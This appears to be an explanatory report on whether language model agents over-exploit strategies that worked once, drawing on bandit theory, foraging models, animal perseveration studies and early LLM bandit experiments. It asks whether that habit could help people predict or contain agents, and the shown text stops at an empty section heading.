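# Do language model agents over-exploit strategies that worked once, and can defenders use it?

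## What exploring, exploiting and perseverating mean

A language model agent is a language model that acts over many steps, using tools and seeing the results. An agent repairing a program may open some files, edit one, run the tests, read the errors and edit again, and may continue for hundreds of steps before it reports back. At almost every step, like a gambler or a foraging animal, it can either repeat what has worked so far or try something whose value is uncertain.

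This report examines whether language model agents repeat what worked once too often, and whether defenders can use that habit. A defender is anyone who monitors, limits or stops an agent, whether its own operator or the target of an attack. An agent that sticks to whatever worked once should be easier to predict, and perhaps easier to contain. Both questions are hard to answer, partly because people use "over-exploiting" for several behaviours that have different causes and show up in different measurements.

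### How an agent's past comes back to it

A language model takes in text and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies the tools, the instructions and the record of past steps. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) gives four conditions for an agent harness. It must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation; give the model tools to observe and change something outside it; manage what text the model receives; and include at least one control, such as a limit or a check, that works whether or not the model follows instructions. "Harness" also has an older use in machine learning, for software that runs a system through standard tasks and grades it afterwards, whereas an agent harness operates during the task.

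*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the instructions, a list of tools, facts about the computer it is running on, and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the request and its output to the prompt, and sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats until the model responds with a final message. Each prompt is an exact prefix of the next one, so at step 200 the model normally receives a transcript of everything since step 1. When the transcript nears the limit of what the model can take in at once, the harness replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation.

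The model's parameters don't change during a task, so anything an agent learns about which approach works comes from this text. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) describes the risk that the record of repeated tool use leads an agent to prefer a few tools, and that the agent may keep preferring them after an unannounced change makes them fail.

### The bandit task and regret

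The simplest formal version of the agent's choice is the bandit task. It is named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits") because it resembles a gambler's choice among several machines that look alike but pay differently. In the basic form described in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), a player has a fixed number of options and a fixed number of rounds. Each round, the player picks one option and sees its reward, but not the rewards the other options would have given. Each option's reward is drawn from its own distribution, which is unknown to the player and stays the same from round to round. For example, a news site that shows a visitor one headline learns whether the visitor clicked on it, but not whether the visitor would have clicked on a different one.

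Exploration means trying options whose value is uncertain in order to learn about them, even if that means worse results in the short run. Exploitation means choosing the option that looks best given what is already known. (This is unrelated to "exploit" in computer security, which means using a flaw in software.) There is a tradeoff between exploration and exploitation because only one option can be tried each round.

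Regret measures how well a player handles the conflict. It is the reward lost by comparison with always choosing the best option. If μ* is the average payoff of the best option, and μ(aₜ) the average payoff of the option chosen in round t, then the regret after T rounds is

R(T) = μ*·T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)].

The formula uses true averages, so choosing an option worth 0.5 when another is worth 0.7 adds 0.2 to the regret, even if the worse option happens to give a reward that time. Some regret is unavoidable, since a player who starts out ignorant has to try bad options to learn that they are bad. How fast regret grows matters more. If a player repeats one mistake for ever, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but under a good rule it grows only with the logarithm of that number.

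### A greedy agent, worked through

Suppose option A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and option B does so with probability 0.7. Otherwise the reward is 0. The agent knows none of this. It follows the greedy rule, which is to try each option once and then always take the one with the higher average reward so far.

With probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, A succeeds on its first try and B does not. A's average is now 1 and B's is 0, so the agent takes A. Later failures can lower A's average, but never to zero, because A has succeeded once. B's average stays at zero unless the agent tries B again. The agent therefore never returns to B, and it earns 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 less per round on average than it would by choosing B. Over 1,000 rounds, its regret is about 200.

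The chance of getting stuck with the worse option, A, is at least 0.15. Both options may also fail on the first try, again with probability 0.15, and the agent then sticks with whichever succeeds next. If it breaks ties with a coin toss, that option is A five times in twelve, which adds about 0.06 to the chance of getting stuck with A. More tries at the start would reduce the risk but not eliminate it. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, describe the same problem and note that a greedy rule can get stuck this way no matter how many times it first samples each option.

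A better rule adds a bonus for uncertainty. The upper confidence bound rule tries each option once and after that picks the option with the highest index, where

index of option a = average payoff of a so far + √(2 ln t / nₐ).

Here t is the number of rounds played, ln is the natural logarithm, and nₐ is the number of times the agent has tried option a. Slivkins credits this version to Auer and colleagues (2002). An option can have a high index because it has given high rewards or because the agent has rarely tried it, and either is a reason to pick it.

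Start this rule from the same bad luck, with A having paid and B having failed, and suppose that A then goes on paying every single time:

| Rounds played | Tries of A | Index of A | Index of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 + 1.18 = 2.18 | 0 + 1.18 = 1.18 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 + 1.05 = 2.05 | 0 + 1.48 = 1.48 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 + 0.96 = 1.96 | 0 + 1.67 = 1.67 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 + 0.90 = 1.90 | 0 + 1.79 = 1.79 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 + 0.85 = 1.85 | 0 + 1.89 = 1.89 |

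After six rounds B has the higher index, so the agent tries it again in the seventh, even though A has never failed. If A fails along the way, the agent returns to B sooner, in the fifth round at the earliest. An option's bonus keeps growing while the agent neglects it, so the agent never abandons any option for good. It therefore keeps trying options that really are worse, at longer and longer intervals, and these tries produce the logarithmic regret.

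Greedy choice is not always a fault. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) proves that when there are very many options, a greedy rule working on a random subset of them has close to the lowest regret that any rule can guarantee. The paper attributes such results to "free" exploration, meaning that with enough options, a greedy rule explores just by moving on from each one that gives poor results.

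### Four behaviours under one name

Over-exploitation is repeating a known option more often than a stated optimal or reference rule would. Without such a rule, calling a behaviour over-exploitation only criticises it. Even with a rule, the term can describe at least four different behaviours.

The greedy agent explores too little. The payoffs stay fixed, and the agent settles on an option before it has enough evidence to do so. To show this, an experimenter who knows which option is best runs the task many times and counts the runs in which the agent never picks that option after some point, such as the halfway mark. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call such a run a suffix failure. They prefer this count to total reward because reward is too noisy to separate good rules from bad ones in experiments of affordable size. They also check for the opposite failure, in which an agent picks all options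 about equally often until the end and never uses what it has learned.

Perseveration means continuing with a once-successful response after conditions have changed and it no longer works. Psychologists test for it with reversal learning, in which the experimenter swaps the rewarded and unrewarded options without notice, and with set-shifting, in which the subject has to change to a new rule or tool when the old one stops working without notice. The classic example of set-shifting is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person works out a sorting rule from the tester's "right" and "wrong", and the tester then changes the rule without saying so.

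A few repeats after the change don't prove perseveration. In *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice*, Lebedeva, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave mice a choice between two turns of a wheel. One was rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swapped after long blocks of trials. An ideal observer, a calculation that draws the best possible inference from past trials, needed 2.2 trials after a swap to get back to 50% correct choices, because the good option fails one time in five anyway and a single failure is weak evidence of a swap. The mice needed 11.3 trials, and the difference between the two numbers is the perseveration. Ye's test for language model agents handles the same difficulty with a control. It splits a run into branches, changes the reliable tool in some of them, leaves it alone in another, and compares the branches.

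Nilsson, Alsiö and colleagues (2015), in *The rat's not for turning*, warn that an animal may also fail to switch after a change because it still avoids the option that used to go unrewarded, whether or not it is still attached to the one that used to be rewarded. The greedy agent above stays away from B purely because B failed once early on. Not every error after a change is perseveration, either. *Feasibility of the Probabilistic Reversal Learning Task as an Outcome Measure* separates perseverative errors, in which a person keeps choosing the old location, from regressive errors, in which the person finds the new location and then returns to the old one.

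An action loop is a repeated sequence of actions that makes no progress. Unlike the other three terms, it doesn't require past success, so an agent that issues the same failing command ten times is in a loop. Loops are easy to count, but the thresholds are a matter of judgement. For text-based simulations of household chores and science experiments, *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) counts a run as looping if the agent repeats any action five or more times in a row, or if one action makes up at least half of all steps. On a simulated shopping site, three identical searches are enough. These counts only identify possible loops, and someone still has to check that the repeats achieved nothing.

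Overharvesting means staying in a patch, a local resource that yields less the longer it is used, for longer than is optimal under the marginal value theorem. Under this theorem, a forager should leave when the patch's current rate of yield falls to the average rate for the whole environment, including travel time. The patch may still be yielding something at that point, and nothing in it has broken or secretly changed. Overharvesting is measured as the observed stay minus the optimal stay.

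One agent can show more than one of these behaviours. If A stops giving rewards after the greedy agent has settled on it, A's average falls towards zero but never reaches it. B's average is zero, so the agent keeps choosing A forever. Exploring too little has led to perseveration, but an observer who saw only the rounds after the change could not tell that this was the cause.

### Why repetition alone proves little

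A good option should be repeated. An agent that knew the payoffs in the worked example would take B in every round, and its record would look more repetitive than the greedy agent's. Sound rules also repeat often. Krishnamurthy and colleagues applied the upper confidence bound rule to sets of 50 histories, each 30 rounds long, and recorded its next choice. The rule picked the best-looking option in 84% of the histories generated by random choice, 66% of those generated by the rule itself, and 55% of those generated by Thompson sampling, another well-founded rule. How greedy the same rule looks therefore depends on the history it starts from.

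The length of a stay in a patch is just as ambiguous. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, the best stay in simulations was 89 seconds when travel between patches was short and 147 seconds when it was long. By that standard, a rat that stayed for 120 seconds would be overharvesting when travel was short and leaving early when it was long.

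Excess repetition can have more than one cause. Lebedeva and colleagues draw on two laws of learning proposed by the psychologist Edward Thorndike. Under the law of effect, a reward makes an action more likely, and under the law of exercise, performing an action is enough to make it more likely. The two can produce very similar sequences of choices. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, simulated learners that gave more weight to good outcomes than to bad ones, and learners that tended to repeat their choices whatever the outcome. When they analysed either kind with a statistical model that included only the other kind's mechanism, the results wrongly indicated that this mechanism was present. They identified the correct mechanism only when the model included both.

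### What a yes would leave open for defenders

Even if the experiments show that language model agents over-exploit, a defender might gain very little from it. The greedy agent is highly repetitive, but nobody can predict before the first round whether it will settle on A or B, because that depends on chance in the early draws. A defender who has watched from the start can work out which one it will repeat, but one who arrives late or sees only some of the actions has to guess. An agent can also stick to one strategy while varying its actions. For example, an intruder can do nothing but guess passwords and never type the same thing twice, and knowing this strategy doesn't tell the defender which account it will try next.

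The useful response also depends on the behaviour. Closing the route an agent has been using is the kind of change reversal experiments make, and a perseverating agent would keep trying the closed route. An agent that had only explored too little might leave soon. If B had worked in one of two early tries, its average would be 0.5, and A's would soon drop below that once A stopped working. An agent in a loop has already stalled, while one that overharvests would give the defender more time to notice it but no hint of where it would go next.

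A defender can also predict an agent that has no fault. An agent that follows the upper confidence bound rule explores as it should but ends up choosing B in most rounds, so a defender who also knows that B is best could forecast its choices well. Whether agents over-exploit therefore doesn't determine whether a defence built on prediction would work, and both the forecasts and the defences have to be tested directly.

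## When to leave a declining resource: theory and animal experiments

In 1976, the ecologist Eric Charnov published the marginal value theorem, the usual standard for judging whether a forager stays too long at a declining resource. Ecologists and psychologists have since tested it on birds, rats, monkeys and people. The resource is usually food, but the same problem arises elsewhere. *Sex differences in patch-leaving foraging decisions in rats* gives the example of reading a journal article. The reader learns a lot quickly from a glance at the figures, picks up detail more slowly from the main text, and gains very little from each further minute spent on the supplementary material.

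### The marginal value theorem

Take a forager that travels for T minutes to reach a patch, stays for t minutes, and then sets off for the next one. Write g(t) for what it gains in t minutes at the patch. Over many such cycles its average intake is

R(t) = g(t) / (t + T).

The best stay is the one that makes R as large as possible. At that point the slope of R is zero:

[g′(t)·(t + T) − g(t)] / (t + T)² = 0, and therefore g′(t) = g(t) / (t + T).

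Here g′(t) is the patch's current rate of yield, and g(t) / (t + T) is the average rate over the whole cycle, including travel. The forager should leave when the current rate has fallen to that average. If the current rate declines throughout, the expression in square brackets also declines, because its slope, g″(t)·(t + T), is negative. The expression can then pass through zero only once, and the solution is a maximum. A longer journey lowers the average, so the current rate takes longer to fall to it and the best stay is longer.

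Suppose an apple tree yields 10 apples in the first minute, and each minute after that it yields 80% as many as the minute before.

| Minutes at the tree | Apples in the last minute | Apples in total | Apples per minute, 3 minutes' travel | Apples per minute, 10 minutes' travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 2.50 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 8.00 | 18.00 | 3.60 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 24.40 | 4.07 | 1.88 |
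| 4 | 5.12 | 29.52 | 4.22 | 2.11 |
| 5 | 4.10 | 33.62 | 4.20 | 2.24 |
| 6 | 3.28 | 36.89 | 4.10 | 2.31 |
| 7 | 2.62 | 39.51 | 3.95 | 2.32 |
| 8 | 2.10 | 41.61 | 3.78 | 2.31 |

With 3 minutes of travel, the best stay is 4 minutes, averaging 4.22 apples a minute including travel. A fifth minute would yield only 4.10 apples. With 10 minutes of travel, the best stay is 7 minutes, because an eighth would yield 2.10 apples, below the average of 2.32 a minute. The tree would eventually yield 50 apples, so a picker who stays 4 minutes leaves about 40% of them unpicked.

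Staying 8 minutes when travel takes 3 gives 3.78 apples a minute, a loss of about 10%. When travel takes 10 minutes, the same stay reduces the rate by only about 0.5%. With the short journey, leaving two minutes early reduces the rate by 15%, but leaving two minutes late reduces it by only 3%, so a forager that overstays slightly gets very little feedback that it is doing anything wrong.

If patches differ in richness, the same threshold applies to all of them, and the forager stays longer in the rich ones because they take longer to sink to it. Davidson and El Hady (2018), in *Foraging as an evidence accumulation process*, give a formula for patches whose yield decays exponentially:

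best stay = A · ln[ρ₀ / (E + s)],

where ρ₀ is the patch's initial yield, A the time constant of its decline, E the average net intake in the environment, and s the forager's constant running cost. The logarithm keeps the differences modest. Among the apple trees above, a single tree with double the usual crop would merit about three extra minutes.

The marginal value theorem assumes, among other things, that the forager maximises only its long-run average intake and knows what that average is. Kilpatrick, Davidson and El Hady (2020), in *Normative theory of patch foraging decisions*, point out that the theorem doesn't explain how an animal would learn the average. They also consider a closed environment in which the forager can return to partly used patches. The quickest way to clear such an environment is to empty each patch before moving on, which would look like gross overharvesting under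 the theorem's usual rule. Nolting, Hinkelman and Brassil, in *A Spatially Explicit Analogue of Charnov's Marginal Value Theorem*, note that the theorem doesn't explicitly model where the patches are.

The theorem also assumes that the forager can't choose its next patch, which comes at random. Zalabak, Bustamante and Kool dropped that assumption in *Model-based planning in structured foraging environments*. Their participants dug coins from three islands whose starting yields drifted over time, and travelled by choosing a boat that usually sailed to a known destination. People left an island sooner when they expected the other two to be rich. The plain theorem can't account for those expectations because it uses only a running average of past takings.

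### Tests in animals and people

Richard Cowie ran one of the best-known early tests in 1977, using great tits, a species of small songbird. The birds searched pots of sawdust in an aviary for pieces of mealworm. Cowie made "travel" longer by fitting the pots with lids that were harder to remove, and the birds stayed longer at each pot. Since then, according to *Dissociating the relationship between time perception and decisions to delay gratification*, researchers have reported behaviour that fits the theorem in monkeys, seals and even plants.

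In *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*, Kane, Bornstein and colleagues (2019) let eight rats press a lever for sugar water. The first press delivered 60, 90 or 120 microlitres, and each later press delivered 8 microlitres less than the one before. A rat could leave the lever by poking its nose into a hole at the back of the chamber, then start on a fresh lever after a delay that stood in for travel. The rats stayed for about 3.5 more presses for every extra 30 microlitres at the start, and for 1.9 more when travel took 30 seconds instead of 10. Both effects are in the direction the theorem predicts, but the rats stayed for 3.4 more presses than it prescribes. This excess was about the same for both travel times.

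In a second experiment, every patch started at 90 microlitres and declined by either 8 or 16 microlitres per harvest. With 12-second harvests and 12-second journeys, the best stay is four harvests for the slow decline and three for the fast one. The rats left sooner when the decline was fast, but they stayed about two harvests too long on average, and overstayed by more when the decline was slow. Staying for six harvests when four are best lowers the rate of intake by only about 4%.

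People behave in much the same way. In *Learning the opportunity cost of time in a patch-foraging task*, Constantino and Daw (2015) had people choose between harvesting a depleting resource and moving to a replenished one. The participants adjusted when the cost of time changed between blocks. A learning rule taken from the theorem explained their individual decisions better than temporal-difference learning, the standard account in neuroscience. Under that rule, the forager keeps a running average of past rewards and leaves when the current yield drops below it. In temporal-difference learning, the learner uses the gap between expected and actual reward to adjust its estimate of an option's value.

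*Chronic and Acute Stress Promote Overexploitation in Serial Decision Making* (Lenow, Constantino and colleagues, 2017) used almost the same task and measured how far people were from the optimum. The 65 participants harvested apples on a screen, earning about a cent per apple. The first harvest from a new tree gave around 10 apples, and each later harvest gave on average 88% of the one before. A harvest took 3 seconds, and moving to a new tree took 6 seconds in some orchards and 12 in others. To earn the most, participants should have left a tree when its yield fell to 6.52 apples in the orchards with short travel times and 5.31 in those with long ones. They lowered their threshold by close to the right amount when travel was longer, but in both kinds of orchard they left at a yield about one apple below the ideal. At that rate of decline, this means roughly one and a half harvests too many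 per tree.

Overharvesting is common but not universal. In *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils*, only the humans overharvested. The experimenters had warned them that trying to find every reward in a display would hurt their overall result, and neither their performance in training nor their answers afterwards suggested that they had misunderstood.

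An average also hides a lot of scatter. Under the theorem, a forager in identical circumstances should leave at exactly the same point every time, and real foragers don't. Scholey, Apps and Humphries (2026), in *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats*, reanalysed two human data sets, with 39 and 29 people, along with the travel experiment of Kane and colleagues. They modelled leaving as a matter of chance:

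probability of leaving now = 1 / [1 + exp(c + B·r)],

where r is the current reward, B is how strongly that reward holds the forager, and c is a tendency to stay or go that doesn't depend on reward. A rule of this kind was enough to explain the scatter. Somebody who knew a forager's c and B could therefore forecast its average stay fairly well and still be wrong about any particular visit.

### Why foragers stay too long

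Several explanations fit the basic finding. Foragers may dislike leaving a patch that still yields rewards. The value they place on a reward may grow more slowly than its size, which would make the large first harvests of a fresh patch less attractive. Or they may discount the future and prefer a small reward now to a larger one after travelling to a new patch.

Kane and colleagues tested these explanations against each other. They doubled the rewards, the decline, the harvest time and the travel time. This leaves every rate unchanged, so the theorem gives the same best stay as before, but the rats stayed 1.9 harvests longer in the doubled version. A fixed dislike of leaving can't explain this, because a dislike equivalent to the same number of microlitres in both versions should matter less when the rewards are twice as large. The researchers then changed when the rats waited, keeping each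 harvest at 15 seconds in total. In one condition, the rat got its sugar water at once and waited about 13 seconds afterwards. In the other, it waited 3 seconds before the reward and about 10 after it. Neither the theorem nor the undervaluing of large rewards predicts a difference, but the rats left 2.3 harvests earlier when they had to wait first.

Discounting would produce that result, but so would ignoring any wait that comes after a reward. Kane and colleagues lengthened that wait from 3 seconds to 12 for a separate group of eight rats, and the rats left earlier, as they should, so they were not ignoring it. The experiments give good evidence for discounting in rats. The model that fitted all of them best was quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which has separate components for short-term and long-term rewards. In a different test, rats chose between small early rewards and large late ones.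 For some rats, the discounting measured in the foraging task fitted these choices as well as the discounting measured in the test itself.

The discounting explanation is harder to extend to people. Lenow and colleagues note that human discounting typically shows up over days or weeks, and would hardly affect a choice about 6 or 12 seconds. They propose instead that people under stress underrate their surroundings. In terms of the apple trees, a picker who believes that travel takes 10 minutes when it takes 3 will stay for 7 minutes instead of 4, and lose about 6%. Participants whose stress hormone rose more during the experiment left their trees later, as did those who reported more stress over the past month. Once the analysis accounted for both measures, it detected no remaining overharvesting. However, the hormone result is weak evidence that stress made people stay longer. The experimenters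 induced stress by having some participants hold an arm in ice-cold water, and being in that group did not by itself predict when people left. The link is with how stressed each person was, and something else about those people might explain it.

Other explanations attribute the long stay to the forager's ignorance, rather than to a mistake or an odd preference as the accounts above do. A forager arriving at a patch doesn't know how good it is and has to work that out from what it finds. Kilpatrick, Davidson and El Hady (2021), in *Uncertainty drives deviations in normative foraging decision strategies*, modelled a forager that does this perfectly using Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on new evidence. The forager starts with a belief about how common rich and poor patches are. It then becomes more confident that the patch is rich with each find, and less confident with each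 stretch without food. Recognising a poor patch takes time, so the forager stays there longer than the theorem prescribes for a patch known to be poor. It can also leave a rich patch too soon, because a run of bad luck can make the patch seem poor.

Uncertainty of this kind produces overharvesting in poor patches and underharvesting in rich ones. The rats in Kane's experiments, however, overharvested in both. They also had little to be uncertain about once they had learned the task, because each lever press delivered a set amount that declined steadily. The idea looks more promising for people in richer environments.

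Harhen and Bornstein (2023), in *Overharvesting in human patch foraging reflects rational structure learning and adaptive planning*, model a forager that doesn't know how many kinds of patch there are, or which kind it is in, and has to infer both. While it is uncertain, its predictions are unreliable, so it gives distant rewards less weight. This favours staying, because the next harvest is immediate and the rewards of leaving come only after the journey. As the forager grows more certain, it discounts less. Harhen and Bornstein tested the model on people who mined gems from deposits that ran down at different speeds on different planets, and the participants adapted to the richness and dynamics of their surroundings in ways that fitted the model. In this model, behaviour that the theorem counts as overharvesting results from sound inference. The experiments with rats don't rule out this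 explanation, because a rat that discounts heavily could be doing so out of uncertainty.

### When staying longer is right

The theorem gives the best time to spend in each patch for a forager that knows the average yield of its environment, recognises each patch and can leave exactly when it means to. If any of these conditions does not hold, the best policy changes.

Imprecise timing is the simplest case. Suppose an apple picker with 3 minutes of travel can't time its departures precisely, and leaves on target, two minutes early, or two minutes late equally often. It averages 4.02 apples a minute if it aims for the "correct" stay of 4 minutes and 4.06 if it aims for 5, because leaving too early loses more than leaving too late. Scholey and colleagues suggest that overharvesting might compensate for random choice in this way, but they leave the question open.

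Lack of knowledge can favour either staying longer or leaving sooner than the theorem prescribes, depending on what the forager doesn't know. Kilpatrick and El Hady (2026), in *Resource depletion accelerates rate learning but not composition learning in patch foraging*, studied an ideal forager in an unfamiliar place. It can learn how rich one patch is by staying there. To learn what share of all patches are rich, it has to visit many of them, so it should leave even good ones early. Eliassen (2009) lists the drawbacks of leaving early: the forager spends more time travelling, during which it doesn't eat, and it risks giving up a good patch too soon.

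Whether a forager should stay or leave after finding food depends on how much patches vary. If patches differ a lot and the forager can't tell them apart on arrival, finding food is evidence of a rich patch and a reason to stay. When all patches hold about the same amount, each find is a reason to leave because less food remains. In Kilpatrick and El Hady's model, the best rule switches from counting finds to timing the gaps between them once the richness of patches varies by more than about a quarter. An observer who doesn't know how much patches vary therefore can't tell whether continuing after a success is a good policy.

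### Perseveration

Each harvest from a declining patch is smaller than the last, so the forager has some warning. But in psychologists' tests for perseveration, the payoff changes abruptly and the subject has to notice. According to *We Move or Are We Moved?*, a clinician named Neisser first used the term in 1895. Clinicians have since applied it to quite different things, from a patient who can't let go of a hand after shaking it to one who keeps giving the answer to the previous question.

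Reversal learning is the most common of these tests in animals. It shows how long an animal keeps making its old choice, as with the slow-switching mice studied by Lebedeva and colleagues. But it can't easily show whether the animal is sticking to a movement, a place, or something more abstract.

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test separates these. The person matches each new card to one of four cards whose shapes differ in colour, form and number. After a run of correct matches, usually ten, the tester changes the rule, for example from colour to form. Someone who keeps sorting by colour after repeatedly being told "wrong" makes perseverative errors. Because the cards keep changing, the person may reach to a different place each time while still following the old rule. *Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis* draws a related distinction between repeating the last action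 and repeating a pattern of actions. By that definition, an animal that keeps alternating left and right regardless of the outcome perseverates without ever doing the same thing twice in a row.

Damage to the frontal lobes often leads to perseveration. *Inferring What to Do (And What Not to)* offers a theoretical explanation. Once a person has begun a course of action, what they see and feel is evidence that they are carrying it out, which favours continuing. Normally the person also predicts where the action will lead and stops when it no longer serves their purpose. If the damage impairs that prediction, only the tendency to continue remains, so a patient asked to clap three times may keep clapping.

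Healthy people also perseverate, including on strategies they worked out themselves. Abraham Luchins showed this in 1942 with water-measuring problems. In one, people had to measure out 100 units using jars that held 21, 127 and 3. The solution is to fill the 127-unit jar, then use it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice, which leaves 100 (127 − 21 − 3 − 3). After several problems that could be solved by the same method, Luchins gave people jars of 23, 49 and 3 and asked for 20. The practised method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but so does 23 − 3. Most people who had done the practice problems used the long method, while those who had not generally saw the short one. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, the long method fails and only 28 − 3 works, and many of the practised people got stuck.

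The same training produced different behaviours on these two problems. On the 20-unit problem, the old method still works, and people who don't look for a better one are exploring too little. Repeatedly trying the old method on the 25-unit problem, where it no longer works, is perseveration.

Sticking with a familiar strategy may be useful, and need not be a sign of laziness or injury. Nilsson and colleagues observe that habit, the opposite of flexibility, is everywhere in animal behaviour, and that researchers have always regarded it as useful because it allows quick responses and frees the mind for other things. Weis and Kunde (2023), in *Perseveration on cognitive strategies*, make a similar suggestion about people. When people can solve a problem either in their heads or with outside help, a large proportion settle almost entirely on one method, which may save them the effort of choosing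 each time.

Samuel Gershman, a psychologist at Harvard, turned this idea into mathematics in *Origin of perseveration in the trade-off between reward and complexity* (2020). A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. Gershman measures its complexity by how much information the agent's actions carry about the situation it is in. An agent that does the same thing everywhere has a policy of zero complexity, and one that tailors its action to every detail has a very complex one. If the agent has only a limited capacity for complexity, the policy that earns the most reward within that limit has the form

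probability of action a in situation s ∝ P(a) · exp[β · Q(s, a)].

Q(s, a) is the value of the action in that situation, and β is larger when the agent can handle more complexity. P(a) is how often the agent takes the action across all situations. P(a) causes the perseveration because it favours whatever the agent usually does, whether or not it suits the current situation.

Suppose an agent has taken action X in 80% of its past choices and Y in 20%, and Y then becomes worth one point more than X. With β = 1, the odds of X against Y are 4 × e⁻¹, or about 1.5 to 1, so the agent still picks X 60% of the time. With β = 3, it picks X only 17% of the time. As the agent goes on choosing, P(a) shifts towards Y and the bias fades. On this account, perseveration results from using a simple policy, and the agent could avoid it only with more capacity than it has.

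Experiments with mice give the idea some support. Lebedeva and colleagues fitted a model to the mice's behaviour that combined learning from reward with perseveration, a tendency to repeat past choices. They then varied the strength of perseveration in simulation. The simulated mice earned the most when it was about as strong as in the real mice, and less when it was much stronger or weaker. But this held only because the simulated mice gave reward too little weight. When that weight was increased and the learning rate lowered, they earned more and perseveration no longer helped. The experiment doesn't show why the real mice learned so weakly from reward, and a limit on complexity is only one possible explanation.

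### What a fair comparison would require

Researchers have begun to test artificial agents on tasks like these. The experiments above show how easy it is to make mistakes when judging whether these agents overstay more than rats or people do.

Harhen (2026), in *Structure inference in complex environments improves from childhood to adulthood*, points out that people in a bandit task repeatedly sample a few fixed options, whereas a forager faces an effectively unlimited supply of alternatives and meets many of them only once. A poor score on a bandit task is therefore weak evidence about performance on a foraging task, and vice versa.

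The experimenter also has to vary the travel time or the rate of decline, and calculate the optimum for each condition. An agent that stayed 8 minutes at every tree, whatever the distance between them, would look like a skilled forager if it were tested only with a 10-minute journey.

Both sides of the comparison need the same information and a similar amount of practice. Lenow's participants knew from their instructions that trees varied in the same way everywhere and that only the travel time would change between orchards. Kane's rats had five days of training in each condition before five days of testing. Practice matters for people as well. In *BitterBuster*, an experiment in a virtual world, participants' average effective reward rate rose from 0.078 in the first round to 0.117 in the third. If the agent starts without such knowledge, its stays should be compared with those of an ideal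 learner that starts knowing equally little, rather than with the theorem.

Travel has to reduce the time the agent has left to collect rewards. A person who travels for 12 seconds loses 12 seconds of paid picking, but a program loses nothing unless the task deducts the journey from a fixed budget of steps. The instructions also have to make clear that the total reward is what counts.

Overstaying can look quite different depending on whether it is measured by extra harvests, the yield at the moment of leaving or the share of reward lost. The rats overstayed by half, for example, but would have lost only 4% of their reward by it. Studies should report the spread of stays as well as the average. Comparisons between people and models also need matching units, because 65 runs of one model are closer to one forager tested 65 times than to 65 different people.

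Excluding participants can also distort the result. Following a rule they had set in advance, Lenow and colleagues removed three people for unusual strategies, one who harvested each tree about once and two who harvested each tree 15 or 16 times. That was reasonable for a study of stress. But if a study comparing people with an artificial agent dropped the people who stayed longest at each tree and kept every run of the agent, the agent would appear slower to leave than people even if it wasn't.

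## Experiments with choices and searches whose payoffs stay fixed

The simplest way to test whether a language model agent repeats itself too much is to keep the payoffs fixed. The experimenter can then work out what a good decision rule would earn, and an agent that ends up on a poor option has failed to find the better one. Most experiments of this kind between 2024 and early 2026 found that agents settled on an option too soon. Newer models have since done far better on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that an agent has to explore. Several experiments suggest that part of the earlier weakness came from agents losing track of what they had already tried.

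### The first bandit tests

Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave bandit tasks to three models from 2023: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In the main version, the model chose one of five buttons in each of 100 rounds. One button paid with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4. Before each choice, the model received a description of the task and the history so far.

The researchers varied the prompt in five ways, which gave 32 designs. The task could be about buttons or advertisements. The prompt could include or omit a hint about the need to balance exploration and exploitation. The history could be a raw list of rounds or a summary with each button's average. The model could name one button or give a probability for each, and it could answer at once or reason in writing first.

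With the most basic prompt, GPT-4 got stuck about as often as the greedy rule. In five of ten runs, it never chose the best button in the last 50 rounds. The same happened in 48% of runs with the greedy rule and 2% with the upper confidence bound rule. In a longer test of 500 rounds, more than 60% of GPT-4's runs ended this way. Other runs found the best button early and stayed with it, so the total reward looked good despite these failures. GPT-4's median reward after 100 rounds was higher than that of the upper confidence bound rule.

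However, GPT-4 passed over the button with the best record so far in nearly half of the rounds, so it was not simply following the greedy rule, which never does this. The upper confidence bound rule did so in only about a quarter of rounds. GPT-4 tended to stick with a single button for a stretch of rounds, and the experiment could not show why.

The only setup that worked used GPT-4 with the hint, the summary of averages, and written reasoning, reinforced by a reminder at the end of the prompt. Over 40 runs of 200 rounds each, this agent neglected the best button throughout the second half in only 3% of runs. Replacing the summary with the raw list raised the figure to 12%. Two other setups, both of which asked for probabilities, made the opposite mistake and spread their choices almost evenly to the end. On an easier task, with four buttons and payoffs of 0.75 and 0.25, most GPT-4 setups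 did well.

Poor results on a bandit task may also come from misreading the evidence. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested exploration and exploitation separately. When the models only had to exploit an existing record, they did worse than a simple linear regression, even with tools and summaries. They were more useful for exploring very large sets of options with meaningful descriptions, because they could suggest sensible candidates. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) instead separates the two skills by measuring how much a perfect exploiter could earn from what the agent discovered. By that measure, models with stronger language and reasoning abilities tended to explore better.

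### Searches with early traps

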